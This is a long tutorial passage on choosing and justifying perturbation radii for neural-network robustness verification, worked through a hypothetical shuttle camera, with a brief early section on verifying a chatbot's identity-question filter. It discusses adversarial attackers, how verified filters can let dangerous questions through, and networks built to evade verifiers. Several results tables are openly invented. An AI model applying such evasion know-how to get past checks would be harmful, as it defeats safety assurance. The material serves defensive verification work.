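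The classifier can be proved robust on a box drawn around such variants and still be wrong, because the box can also contain an unrelated sentence, which the classifier must then treat as a question about the chatbot. For a filter, this error does fairly little harm, since a user who asks about something else loses nothing by learning that they are talking to a machine. If the boxes enclosed sentences that the chatbot may answer freely, the same error could let a dangerous question through a verified filter. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter has to catch. They also propose reporting how many boxes contain at least one sentence of the wrong class.

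A chatbot's operator can improve on generated variants by collecting what users type. If 430 of 1,000 logged questions about the chatbot's identity fall inside a proved box, coverage is 43%, and the other 570 show which variants are missing. The team should set aside some of the logged questions when it builds new boxes, so that it can use them to measure coverage again.

### Deliberate attack

Measurements and variants don't help much against someone who wants the network to fail. Noise has a distribution that doesn't react to the network. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a fixed method of attack also produces a distribution of inputs, and a defender who sees enough of them can train against it. But an attacker who moves second can study the defence and choose different inputs. A coverage level of 99.9%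 is then meaningless, because the attacker will choose from the remaining 0.1%.

The limits have to come from what the attacker can reach, what it would cost, and what someone would notice. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by how freely they can choose the input:

- The change must be impossible for a person to detect.
- The change may be obvious, but the content has to survive.
- Any input will do as long as it doesn't look suspicious.
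- Any input will do as long as it contains a certain payload, such as working malware.
- Any input at all will do.

They illustrate the second case with a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to escape automatic detection. The viewers are on the pirate's side and only want to see the fight, so the pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen. A limit of 8 grey levels does not describe these changes.

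It doesn't describe most attackers of the shuttle either. Nobody on board watches the camera's images, so a change doesn't have to be invisible. The limits depend on the attacker's access:

| Attacker | What they can change | What limits them | Region for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by with a sticker | Part of an obstacle's surface | Size of the sticker | Any values in a small patch |
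| Passer-by with a lamp | Light that enters the lens | Power and distance of the lamp | A range for glare |
| Someone who controls one camera's data | Every pixel value | A comparison with a second camera | An L∞ ball |
| Someone who controls the braking software | Everything | Nothing | None |

Suppose the sticker measures 20 by 30 cm and the camera has a field of view of 60 degrees. At 15 m, a pixel covers about 7.7 cm, so the sticker touches at most 4 by 5 pixels, or 60 values. At 5 m it touches up to 9 by 13 pixels, or 351 values. Each of those values may change by the full 255 levels, and the others stay the same. The team can justify its choice of sticker size by asking how large an object someone could attach before the operator's daily inspection finds it. It has to repeat the proof for each possible sticker position.

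The third attacker is the one for whom a small L∞ radius makes sense. If the software rejects every frame in which the two cameras differ by more than 12 levels at any value, the attacker can move each value at most 12 levels away from what the second camera recorded. The radius then comes from the detector's threshold. An engineer can justify it, and can also reduce it by buying better cameras. (In practice, the cameras see the road from slightly different positions, so the software would first have to align the images.)

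The fourth attacker needs no adversarial image, so the defence has to be access control. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point, that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the goal, studying adversarial inputs may miss what matters for security. Someone who wants the shuttle to crash could put tape over the lens. The team should make sure the software detects a covered lens before spending months on proofs about stickers.

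### Whether small-norm limits are worth testing

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most papers on defending against small perturbations studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They don't object to norms as such, and they cite work on spam filters that gives a realistic reason for limiting how many features an attacker may change. They ask researchers who claim a security benefit to describe at least one plausible attacker to whom the assumed limits apply.

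*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concedes that the norm-limited attacker is "highly limited" and an imperfect match for real threats. It argues that the precise limits still let researchers compute how robust a network is and compare defences properly, and that a network that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. On this view, the small ball is a minimum test, and passing it proves little about robustness to realistic attackers.

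A failure in the small ball proves that a network is vulnerable to a realistic attacker if that attacker can make every change the ball allows. An attacker who controls the camera's data can do so for any radius up to 12 levels, so a counterexample at 8 levels is a working attack. An attacker with a sticker can't, because the ball's counterexamples change the whole image and the sticker changes only 20 pixels. A network could fail at 2 levels and still withstand every sticker, or pass at 2 levels and be fooled by one. For the sticker attacker, the "almost certainly" is therefore an empirical prediction. It may well be right, since fragile networks tend to be fragile in many ways, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

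Recent work hasn't settled the matter, though the argument has moved away from attackers. Estornell, Jung and Everett's 2025 criticism of pixel balls concerns the region's shape. According to the leaning-digits benchmark proposal in the 2026 competition, researchers study norm-bounded changes more often, although real-world shifts are of practical interest. The proposer of the certified-training benchmark, whose radii are 1/255 to 8/255, calls its instances "practically relevant" because slow verification now holds back progress in training robust networks. That is a good reason to keep small balls in a competition, but it has nothing to do with who would attack the classifier.

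The shuttle team could still run the minimum test at 8 grey levels, provided it keeps the result separate from the proof at 6 levels for sensor noise. If the test finds a counterexample between 6 and 8 levels, the claim about sensor noise still holds, but the team would have to work out whether anyone could get that image into the camera. If only someone with control of the data cable could, the cheapest fix may be to protect the cable.

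## Checking the radius against the true label, the network and the verifier

The shuttle team now has a radius of 6 grey levels for noise, rounding and drift. Before attempting a proof, the team should check that the correct answer stays the same throughout the region. A verifier can't detect a change in the correct answer, because it only compares the network's answers with one another.

### Digits that change inside a proved region

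Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested an MNIST network whose developers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly when every pixel may change by up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within that limit that would make a person see a different digit. Their program took a test digit, found the most similar digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

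Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of raters agreed on a label other than the original.

| Radius | Changed by the program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The raters were reliable, since all of them gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. On the program's 100 digits at radius 0.4, the certified network kept the original label for 96% but agreed with the raters on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the raters on 12%, about the rate expected from random guessing.

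The proof is correct, but its radius is above the label limit of many digits. The network could still score well on the test set because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits and almost nothing between one digit and another. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often, and one trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

At radius 0.4, changes made by hand succeeded more than twice as often as those made by the program. A search that finds no label changes is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

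### Distances between classes

Another check takes less work because it needs no raters. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest such distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

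| Dataset | Typical radius in their comparison | Smallest distance | Half the distance, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 27 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 23 |

(For SVHN, they first removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, and they treated Restricted ImageNet similarly.)

Half the distance matters because of a theorem in the same paper. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is both accurate and robust at radius r. After a change of size r, an image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so no other class can be closer.

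The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but half the distance is not a safe radius. For MNIST, half the distance is 0.37, yet people relabelled a fifth of the program's digits at a radius of 0.3. The dataset contains only some of the possible images, and the nearest "5" in it may be much further from a given "3" than the nearest "5" that someone could draw. The measured distance does give an upper bound on the label limit. The image halfway between a cat and a dog can't have both labels, so the label limit of at least one of the two is no more than half the distance between them.

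Class separation distance is also a poor guide to choosing a training radius. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training at less than a fifth of the radius derived from this distance. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, the best training radius was about twice the derived one.

The shuttle team can search its recordings for pairs of frames whose true distances differ by more than 2 m. If two such frames are within 12 grey levels of each other in the L∞ norm, the image halfway between them lies in both regions of radius 6. The specification then forces at least one estimate to be wrong, as with the earlier pair at 20 m and 23 m. Pairs this close are likely only in fog or darkness, because otherwise some edge in the picture will have moved.

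### Human studies at 8/255

The customary radius of 8/255 is large enough to change the true label of some photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the other 2,629 attacked images. The team treated an image as invalid unless at least two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave the correct label.

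By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters made the same wrong choice as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%. There were only three raters, and they were not independent because they belonged to the research team. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and the team examined only the images on which it succeeded. A search for perturbations that change people's answers would probably find more than 7%.

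*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same effect for attacks on a different classifier at 8/255.

The direction of a change matters as much as its size. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), raters named the category of altered images. Small changes computed with an ordinary network hardly affected their answers. Changes with an L2 size of 30, computed with a network trained for robustness, led raters to name a different category from the original about 90% of the time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the cloud that darkens the shuttle's picture by 20 levels also has an L2 size of about 30, but it would not make anyone misjudge the distance.

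Surveys of whether people can see a perturbation don't establish the radius at which the true label changes, because a person can notice speckles on a photograph of a bird and still name the bird correctly. In the survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants judged whether each of 50 bird pictures, altered by 0 to 8/255, had been tampered with.

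*SORA* (2026) lowers the perturbation radius to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images, partly to avoid changing the true label, and keeps 8/255 for its other datasets because earlier work used it. A pathologist could use a set of altered images to test whether 3/255 is small enough to preserve the label.

### Testing the edge of the region

The design of Tramèr and colleagues adapts well to the shuttle:

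1. Choose the frames in which a small change is most likely to matter, such as thin obstacles and dusk scenes, and add a random sample from the rest of the domain.
2. For each frame, build images at the edge of the region that are meant to change the answer. Raise the pole and lower the wall, move the frame towards one with a different distance, or give a person an image editor with the limit built in.
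3. Mix in unaltered frames, and ask people the question that matters for braking, such as whether there is an obstacle within 15 m.
4. Fix the rule for a changed answer in advance, for example 70% agreement.
5. Record the error rate on altered and unaltered frames for each kind of scene.

Random noise cannot replace step 2. If each of the 630 values on the pole moves up or down by 6 levels at random, their average changes by only about 0.24 levels, and the pole stays where it was.

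Lidar can't replace the raters in step 3, because it measures the scene, not the altered picture. For a physical change such as a camera tilt, the team can calculate the correct distance, so it needs no raters.

Invented results might look like this:

| Frames | Number | Wrong when unaltered | Wrong at radius 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, wide obstacles | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Daylight, posts 2 cm wide | 100 | 3 | 71 |
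| Dusk | 100 | 4 | 38 |

With no errors in 300 frames, the team can be 95% confident that this search would succeed on fewer than 1% of similar frames. The team could have calculated why the posts fail. At 15 m, a 2 cm post is about one sensor pixel wide, so averaging leaves it a contrast of only 7.5 levels, and a change of 3.75 levels can hide it. The team needs a sharper input image or a radar to detect thin posts. Until it has one, the claim for the camera has to exclude them.

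### Finding the critical radius

Once the region has passed this test, the team can compare it with the network's critical radius at each frame, which bisection finds with repeated verifier queries. Suppose that, with an output tolerance of 1 m, the verifier has found a counterexample at 32 grey levels:

1. Try 16, halfway between 0 and 32. The verifier answers "violated", so the critical radius is below 16.
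2. Try 8. The answer is "proved", so it is at least 8.
3. Try 12. Violated.
4. Try 10. Violated.
5. Try 9. Proved.

The critical radius is between 9 and 10. If the verifier times out at 10 in step 4, the team knows only that the critical radius is between 8 and 12. It should record both ends and try other values between them. An attack such as PGD can lower the upper end with little computation, but only if its images stay inside the region. The 2025 note on self-ensembles corrects an evaluation that reported almost no robustness on CIFAR-100 after using changes much larger than 8/255. Within that limit, the classifier's accuracy stayed above 20%.

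Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used this kind of search on 12 small MNIST networks. They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, dropped those that a network misclassified, and searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, with a one-hour limit per query. When queries timed out at radii between a proof and a counterexample, they recorded the largest proved radius.

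Bisection over 200 values should need at most 8 queries, but it averaged 12.7 because a timeout doesn't halve the range. Running two queries at once cut the average time per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9, since a proof at the larger radius also holds at the smaller one, and a counterexample at the smaller radius also applies at the larger. Checking a required radius takes less computation, because it needs only one query per frame. The shuttle team could run that query on every test frame and use bisection only on a sample.

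### Why the average misleads

Bosman and colleagues found that the ranking of networks by robustness can reverse as the radius grows, so choosing the better network requires specifying how large the disturbances are. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. This distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. Suppose that the shuttle's critical radii are log-normal with a median of 9 grey levels and that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is then 10.2 levels, above the required 6, but 21% of the frames have a critical radius below 6, and 5% have one below 4. Larger radii on other frames don't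 make up for these, because a large margin on an empty road doesn't help the shuttle stop in front of a pole.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, therefore replace the mean with a low quantile, such as the radius that 95% of correctly classified inputs withstand. They also give a confidence interval for it that requires no assumption about the distribution. With 200 critical radii, this interval runs from the 5th to the 17th smallest value for the 5% quantile, at about 95% confidence. In tests on three MNIST networks, reliably identifying the more robust of two networks took at least 200 images with this method and about 100 with a version that assumes a log-normal distribution.

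The log-normal shortcut is riskier for a safety case. With about 100 images per network, the test can miss a sizeable departure from the log-normal shape, especially among the weakest inputs. The distribution also didn't fit most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained for robustness, which are the ones an engineer would want to use.

The weak inputs also differ between networks. The average rank correlation between two networks' critical radii was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, so a list of difficult frames from an earlier network is of limited use for testing its replacement.

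Both papers argue against judging a network at a single fixed radius, partly because an expert may not know the right one in advance. That is a good reason to report the whole distribution of critical radii when comparing networks, but the distribution shows only how far a network is stable, including how much margin it has and where the weak frames are. The share of frames proved at 6 levels decides whether the network passes, so the team should record the two results separately.

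### Variation between training runs

Certified robustness also varies with the random seed used in training. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, and the share of test images certified robust had a standard deviation of 28.9 points at ε = 0.007. For ten networks trained on Mars frost images, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. They stopped each training run at a set test accuracy and ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images. None of the 11 papers they surveyed gave a confidence interval for certified robustness, and the largest improvement any of them claimed was 9.85 points.

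Part of this spread may come from the verifier. Timeouts lower the certified share just as real counterexamples do, so some seeds may have produced networks that are hard to verify rather than fragile.

Le and Cao also tested whether seeds that gave high certified counts on some images did so on others. They split the 100 images into halves and compared each network's certified counts on the two. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 for the frost networks. With only ten networks, the true correlation behind that 0.31 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

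A proof applies to one network, so this variation doesn't weaken the proof for the network that the shuttle carries, but the team can't transfer the result to a retrained version. Le and Cao object to picking the best seed after verification. For the shuttle, doing so is defensible if the team chooses among the ten networks on one set of frames and reports the result on a separate set.

### When the network falls short

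Suppose the verifier finds counterexamples at radius 6 on 100 of 2,000 frames. The team can respond honestly in several ways, each of which changes the claim differently.

| Response | What changes | The claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better sensor or filtering | The operational bound falls | Same promise, smaller radius |
| Separate parameters for shared errors | The region loses impossible images | Same disturbances, tighter region |
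| Retraining | The critical radii | Same promise, new network |
| Narrower domain | The conditions of use | Same radius, fewer conditions |
| Runtime check | The reaction to bad conditions | Correct within tolerance, or the shuttle slows down |
| Larger output tolerance | The braking budget | Same inputs, larger permitted error |
| Probabilistic claim | "Every" becomes "nearly every" | Failure is rare under a stated noise model |

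Filtering is often the easiest option. The shuttle's network reads only every third frame, so the software could average each group of three. That would cut the noise limit from 4.25 levels to about 2.5 and the whole budget from 5.75 to about 4. But the shuttle moves 0.67 m during those frames, which shifts objects at the side of the picture by about 5 pixels. Averaging would blur thin posts there, so the team would have to repeat the label check.

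Retraining leaves the requirement unchanged but can increase the network's error on undisturbed frames, as the lower ordinary accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 than at 2/255 suggests. If that error rises from 0.8 m to 1.3 m, it exceeds the 1 m allotted to it in the error budget, however robust the network has become.

A narrower domain has to exclude conditions the shuttle can recognise, such as a roof-sensor reading below a set level. Deleting the 100 failed frames from the test set doesn't prevent the shuttle from encountering similar frames on the road. If they represent 5% of what the camera sees, one arrives every two seconds on average. A runtime check can enforce the limit during a drive, but the check can fail too, so the claim has to include its error rate.

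Raising the output tolerance δ requires a shorter stopping distance. At 9 m/s on a dry road, the shuttle needs 9.9 m to stop, which leaves 5.1 m of the 15 m. Subtracting 0.9 m for the gap between estimates and 1 m for the error on undisturbed frames leaves about 3 m for δ. If a network's estimate moves by up to 0.2 m per grey level, raising δ from 1 m to 3 m increases the radius it can withstand from 5 levels to 15.

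Lowering the specified radius to 5.5 because one frame's critical radius is 5.5 doesn't belong in the table. Every response there changes the shuttle, its conditions of use or the promise, and this changes only a number in a file. The team may still correct a mistake in the derivation, such as counting the rounding error twice. The correction has to be justified without reference to the verifier's result, and the team should make it even if it increases the radius.

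### Probabilistic claims

A probabilistic claim limits how often random noise may cause a failure, but does not guarantee the label for every input in the region. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derives such claims from ordinary verification methods, which bound the network's output above and below by linear functions of the input that hold throughout the ball. The minimum of the lower function over the ball gives the usual proof. If the noise has a known distribution, such as independent errors within fixed limits, the distribution of the linear function can be derived from it, which gives a lower bound on the probability that the label stays the same.

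The potential gain is large because independent errors mostly cancel. If a linear function gives equal weight to all 150,528 values of the shuttle's image, the worst-case perturbation changes it by about 180 times the limit that uniform random noise stays within with 99.99% probability. Weng and colleagues measured much smaller gains in the certified radius at that probability, up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. This is probably because the linear functions still have to bound the network over the whole ball, and they become looser as the ball grows.

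For the shuttle, 99.99% is also too low. It allows a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per frame, or one failure every 17 minutes at ten frames a second, while the looser budget from the hazard analysis was 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ for each frame near an obstacle.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* presents PROVERO, a tool that runs the network on random inputs from the region until it can decide whether the share that fail is below a threshold. The user sets the threshold, the margin of error and the confidence level. PROVERO needs no access to the network's weights, so it works on networks that are too large for a conventional verifier. Simple sampling would need more than 55 million runs to decide whether the failing share is below 10% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, which would take over 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a large image network. PROVERO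 uses a sequence of tests that usually needs far fewer runs.

Plain sampling cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that the rate at one frame is below 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, the shuttle team would need about 9 million runs without a failure, which would take 2.5 hours at a millisecond per run. Showing that the rate is below the strict budget of 2.8 × 10⁻¹² would take 34 years per frame.

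The failing share and the critical radius can also rank networks differently. One network may fail over a large part of the ball even though its nearest counterexample is far from the input, while another fails only in a tiny region close to the input. The first is more vulnerable to random noise, and the second is more vulnerable to an attacker. For a claim about noise, the samples have to follow the camera's measured errors, because no real sensor has errors spread uniformly over the ball.

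Two newer methods mentioned earlier can also support a probabilistic claim. Levene and Harris's 2026 bound applies to random noise, and the 2025 method based on worst-case CVaR is an option for an engineer who distrusts the normal model.

### Timeouts favour small radii

Proofs become harder as the radius grows, so a slow verifier makes small radii look better than they are by comparison. An invented test on 1,000 frames shows the effect:

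| Radius | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Proved among all frames | Proved among answered frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 960 | 10 | 30 | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | 820 | 50 | 130 | 82% | 94% |
| 6 | 540 | 120 | 340 | 54% | 82% |

At the required radius of 6, 340 frames have no answer, so the network could be robust on anywhere from 54% to 88% of the frames. The 54% result is therefore not enough reason to adopt radius 4, where the result is 82%. Leaving out the unknown frames would also raise the result at radius 6 to 82%, but without any additional proofs. The team should report the proved, disproved and unknown counts, treat unknown frames as not proved, and spend more computing time on them before it changes anything else.

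The bias can also work against the better network. When Bosman and colleagues trained a small MNIST network for robustness in two ways, its critical radii grew, but the number of timeouts rose 69-fold with one method and 59-fold with the other. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, the verifier answered no queries on 62% of the images. Bosman and colleagues excluded that architecture from further analysis and concluded that exact verification still takes too much computation to produce dependable distributions for such networks.

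For traffic-sign networks, the verifier could usually prove robustness at some radius, but the average gap between the largest proved radius and the smallest known counterexample was up to 0.048, or 12 grey levels. For the shuttle, a gap that wide could run from 3 levels to 15, leaving it unknown whether the network meets a requirement of 6.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. The computer in the shuttle rounds after every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer subtracts first. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that changes with the hardware, software library or batch size.

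In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a correct proof about the exact network need not hold for the deployed one. They also built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. Every verifier they tested, including those that account carefully for their own rounding errors, missed the bad behaviour in at least one network.

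Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so the result matters most to a manufacturer that buys its network from an outside supplier. In an ordinary network, rounding usually moves the output very little, and the danger is mainly in frames where the proof has almost no margin. Errors also occur without anyone intending them. Le and Cao cite a benchmark on floating-point arithmetic in which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

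The shuttle team can leave room for rounding by proving a tolerance of 0.95 m instead of 1 m and showing that the deployed estimate stays within 2.5 cm of the exact one. The property compares two estimates, so their errors can add up to 5 cm. Comparing the two versions on a million frames supports the 2.5 cm limit but doesn't prove it. A proof requires arithmetic with known rounding. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a definite limit, and to environments that always add numbers in the same order. If the verifier uses that order and the same precision, a simple method that carries lower and upper limits through the network also covers the deployed result.

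The proof therefore depends on the shuttle's computer as well as its network. If the manufacturer moves from 32-bit to 8-bit weights to save power, the network computes a different function, and the team has to verify it again at the same radius of 6 grey levels.

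## Writing the justification and judging it

The shuttle team now has a radius of 6 grey levels, the measurements that support it and a set of verifier results. An assessor who took no part in the work needs all of this in one document, a justification record, and so does the team that replaces the camera three years later.

A radius is an assumption about the world. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled machines. In its account, an assumption connects a property proved about a model to the same property of the real machine. If the assumption fails, the proof is still correct but doesn't show that the real machine has the property. The papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and Li and colleagues advise authors to state noise bounds and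 show how the results change with tighter and looser ones.

They also excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing could show them to be false. "The camera has normal noise" has the same problem, but a technician can test "the noise has a standard deviation of at most 2.1 grey levels" by photographing a blank wall.

### What goes into the record

1. The source of the disturbance and its physical size. Noise of 80 electrons stays 80 electrons when someone rewrites the image software, but its size in grey levels may change.
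2. The unit of the radius, and the point in the processing chain where it applies. The same sensor noise is 0.5 grey levels after averaging and 10.8 after sharpening.
3. The norm or shape. Six grey levels as an L∞ radius can erase a faint pole, whereas a shift of the whole picture by six levels can't.
4. The coverage level, and the failure rate behind it. Coverage of 99.9% sounds high, but at ten frames a second it allows one excursion every 100 seconds.
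5. The assumptions about independence and about the tail of the distribution. The coverage level depends on them, and the verifier's output looks the same whether they hold or not.
6. Evidence on the label limit, because a verifier can't detect that the correct answer has changed.
7. The date on which the team fixed the radius, and the date of the first verifier results. If the results came first, the assessor needs to know what the team changed after seeing them.
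8. The inputs around which the team checked the property, and how it chose them. A thousand frames of empty road are easier than a thousand frames with a pedestrian.
9. The results at half, one and two times the radius.
10. The measurements in service that would show that an assumption has failed, each with a number that triggers a reaction.

The second entry matters most when the preprocessing is unusual. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, study a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Its software divides each camera image into boxes of 16 by 16 pixels and gives the network the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box. On an evenly grey surface, the brightest pixels tend to be those that noise has brightened, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey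 levels raises the average by almost 4. A later step resets the average brightness of the whole picture, but noise is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones, so some of the increase remains. A reader couldn't work out this effect from a radius given without a location.

The ninth entry shows how much the conclusion depends on the exact radius. If a network passes on 95% of frames at 6 levels and 93% at 12, it hardly matters whether the noise is 5 or 7 levels. If the pass rate instead drops to 10% at 12, the measurements behind the 6 deserve close attention. The result at half the radius is useful when a network fails, because a slightly better camera won't be enough if the network also fails at 3 levels.

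### The shuttle's record

The entries below use the numbers already derived for the shuttle. The dates and the results at 3 and 12 levels are invented for the example.

| Entry | Shuttle |
|---|---|
| Source and physical size | Random camera noise of about 80 electrons at the brightness of the wall (2.0 grey levels); drift of the dark signal, up to 1 level; rounding, up to 0.5 |
| Unit and point in the chain | Grey levels from 0 to 255 at the network's input, after 4 by 4 averaging and before scaling; 6 levels are 0.0235 on the 0 to 1 scale |
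| Shape | L∞ ball of radius 6, clipped to the range 0 to 255, with one exposure factor between 0.97 and 1.03 for the whole frame |
| Coverage and failure rate | At most 10⁻⁷ excursions an hour, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per frame; 8.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.75, rounded up to 6 |
| Independence and tail | Errors of neighbouring sensor pixels are independent; noise is normal out to 8.5 standard deviations, tested to about 7 |
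| Label limit | At most 15 levels for the grey pole in daylight, and 7.5 for a pole 8 cm wide that falls across two pixels; no wrong answers on 300 altered daylight frames |
| Dates | Radius fixed on 3 March; first verifier run on 20 April |
| Inputs | 1,000 daylight frames with obstacles at least 8 cm wide, each the average of 100 shots of a still scene |
| Results at 3 levels | 900 proved, 25 violated, 75 unknown |
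| Results at 6 levels | 540 proved, 120 violated, 340 unknown |
| Results at 12 levels | 30 proved, 690 violated, 280 unknown |
| Warning signs in service | Noise above 2.1 levels on a blank wall, an offset above 1 level, or light below the daylight limit at the roof sensor |

The minimum width of 8 cm follows from the radius. Shifting the pole and the background by 6 levels in opposite directions can erase a contrast of 12. At 15 m, one pixel of the network's image covers about 7.7 cm, so an 8 cm pole can lie half in one pixel and half in the next. Each pixel then shows about half the pole's contrast of 30, or 15 levels, which is still above 12. A thinner pole could disappear within the region, so the claim has to exclude it.

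The trigger of 2.1 levels comes from working the derivation backwards. Rounding and drift use 1.5 of the 6 levels, which leaves 4.5 for noise. Dividing by the coverage factor of 8.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.53 after averaging, or 2.1 on the sensor before averaging. The camera's measured noise was 2.0, so the margin is only 6%, and rounding 5.75 up to 6 doesn't allow for much ageing.

This record supports the radius but doesn't show that the network is good enough. The verifier found counterexamples on 120 frames and was inconclusive on 340. An assessor can accept the radius and still send the network back for more work. Keeping the two decisions separate also makes it harder for the team to improve the network's result by changing the radius.

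### From the record to an argument

Safety engineers often write such reasoning in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which Dong, Huang and colleagues use in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. A claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims, and any assumption that needs its own justification becomes a side-claim that also needs support.

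For the shuttle, the top claim is that in daylight, with obstacles at least 8 cm wide, the camera's disturbances leave the specified region at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour, and the correct answer is the same throughout the region. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The noise at the network's input is at most 0.53 levels | Two frames of a blank wall give 2.0 levels on the sensor, and averaging divides this by 4 | The errors of the 16 pixels in a block are independent (weakest link) |
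| Noise of that size leaves its limits at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour | The normal model, and a day's recording that agrees with it out to about 7 standard deviations | The distribution keeps its shape between 7 and 8.5 |
| Rounding, drift and exposure stay within their limits | The software's design, the supplier's guarantee and a test of each of the 40 cameras | The tests included the highest temperature the cameras reach |
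| The correct answer doesn't change | People gave no wrong answers on 300 frames altered within the region | The alterations were close to the worst possible |

The first assumption is the weakest because the margin is thin and the assumption is probably false. A correlation of just 0.008 between the errors of every pair of pixels in a block raises the noise after averaging to 0.53 levels, which uses up the whole margin. A camera that estimates missing colours from neighbouring pixels produces far more correlation than that. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the noise after averaging is 1 level and the total is 10 levels instead of 5.75.

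Fortunately the team can replace the assumption with a measurement. It repeats the two-frame test on the wall, this time after averaging but before rounding. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.71 levels, the noise in one frame is 0.5 and the claim holds. Above 0.75 it fails. Each frame has 150,528 values, so a single pair gives the answer to within about 0.2%. (An engineer who had measured at the network's input from the start would never have needed the assumption.)

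The next weakest point is then the tail of the distribution, where extrapolation supplies 0.75 of the 4.25 levels allowed for noise.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) includes templates for argument defeaters, which are reasons a step in an argument might not hold. For the shuttle, the camera's colour estimation is a defeater for the first claim. Writing the defeater beside the claim, with the measurement that would show whether it applies, saves the assessor from having to discover it.

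Even a perfect argument for the region doesn't show that the vehicle is safe. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao et al., 2020) points out that evidence such as local robustness on a given input can't justify a system's safety by itself. Suppose the team retrains its network and the verifier proves all 1,000 frames. If those frames are a random sample of the domain, the team can be 95% confident that the network lacks robustness on fewer than 0.3% of all frames. At ten frames a second, that still allows about 108 such frames an hour. Most would do no harm under random noise, but the proofs don't show this, so the team needs a separate estimate of how often noise causes a failure on these frames.

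### The assessor's questions

An assessor can ask the following questions in order. Anyone with the record can answer the first four without running a verifier, and a bad answer to an early question often makes the later ones pointless.

| Question | Poor answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the change, and how large is it physically? | "8/255 is standard in the literature" | It gives no cause |
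| In what unit is the radius, and where does it apply? | "ε = 0.0235" | This is 6 grey levels on a 0 to 1 scale and 3 on a −1 to 1 scale |
| Which camera did you measure, and in what conditions? | "A similar model in our laboratory" | A camera with 10% more noise breaks the shuttle's argument |
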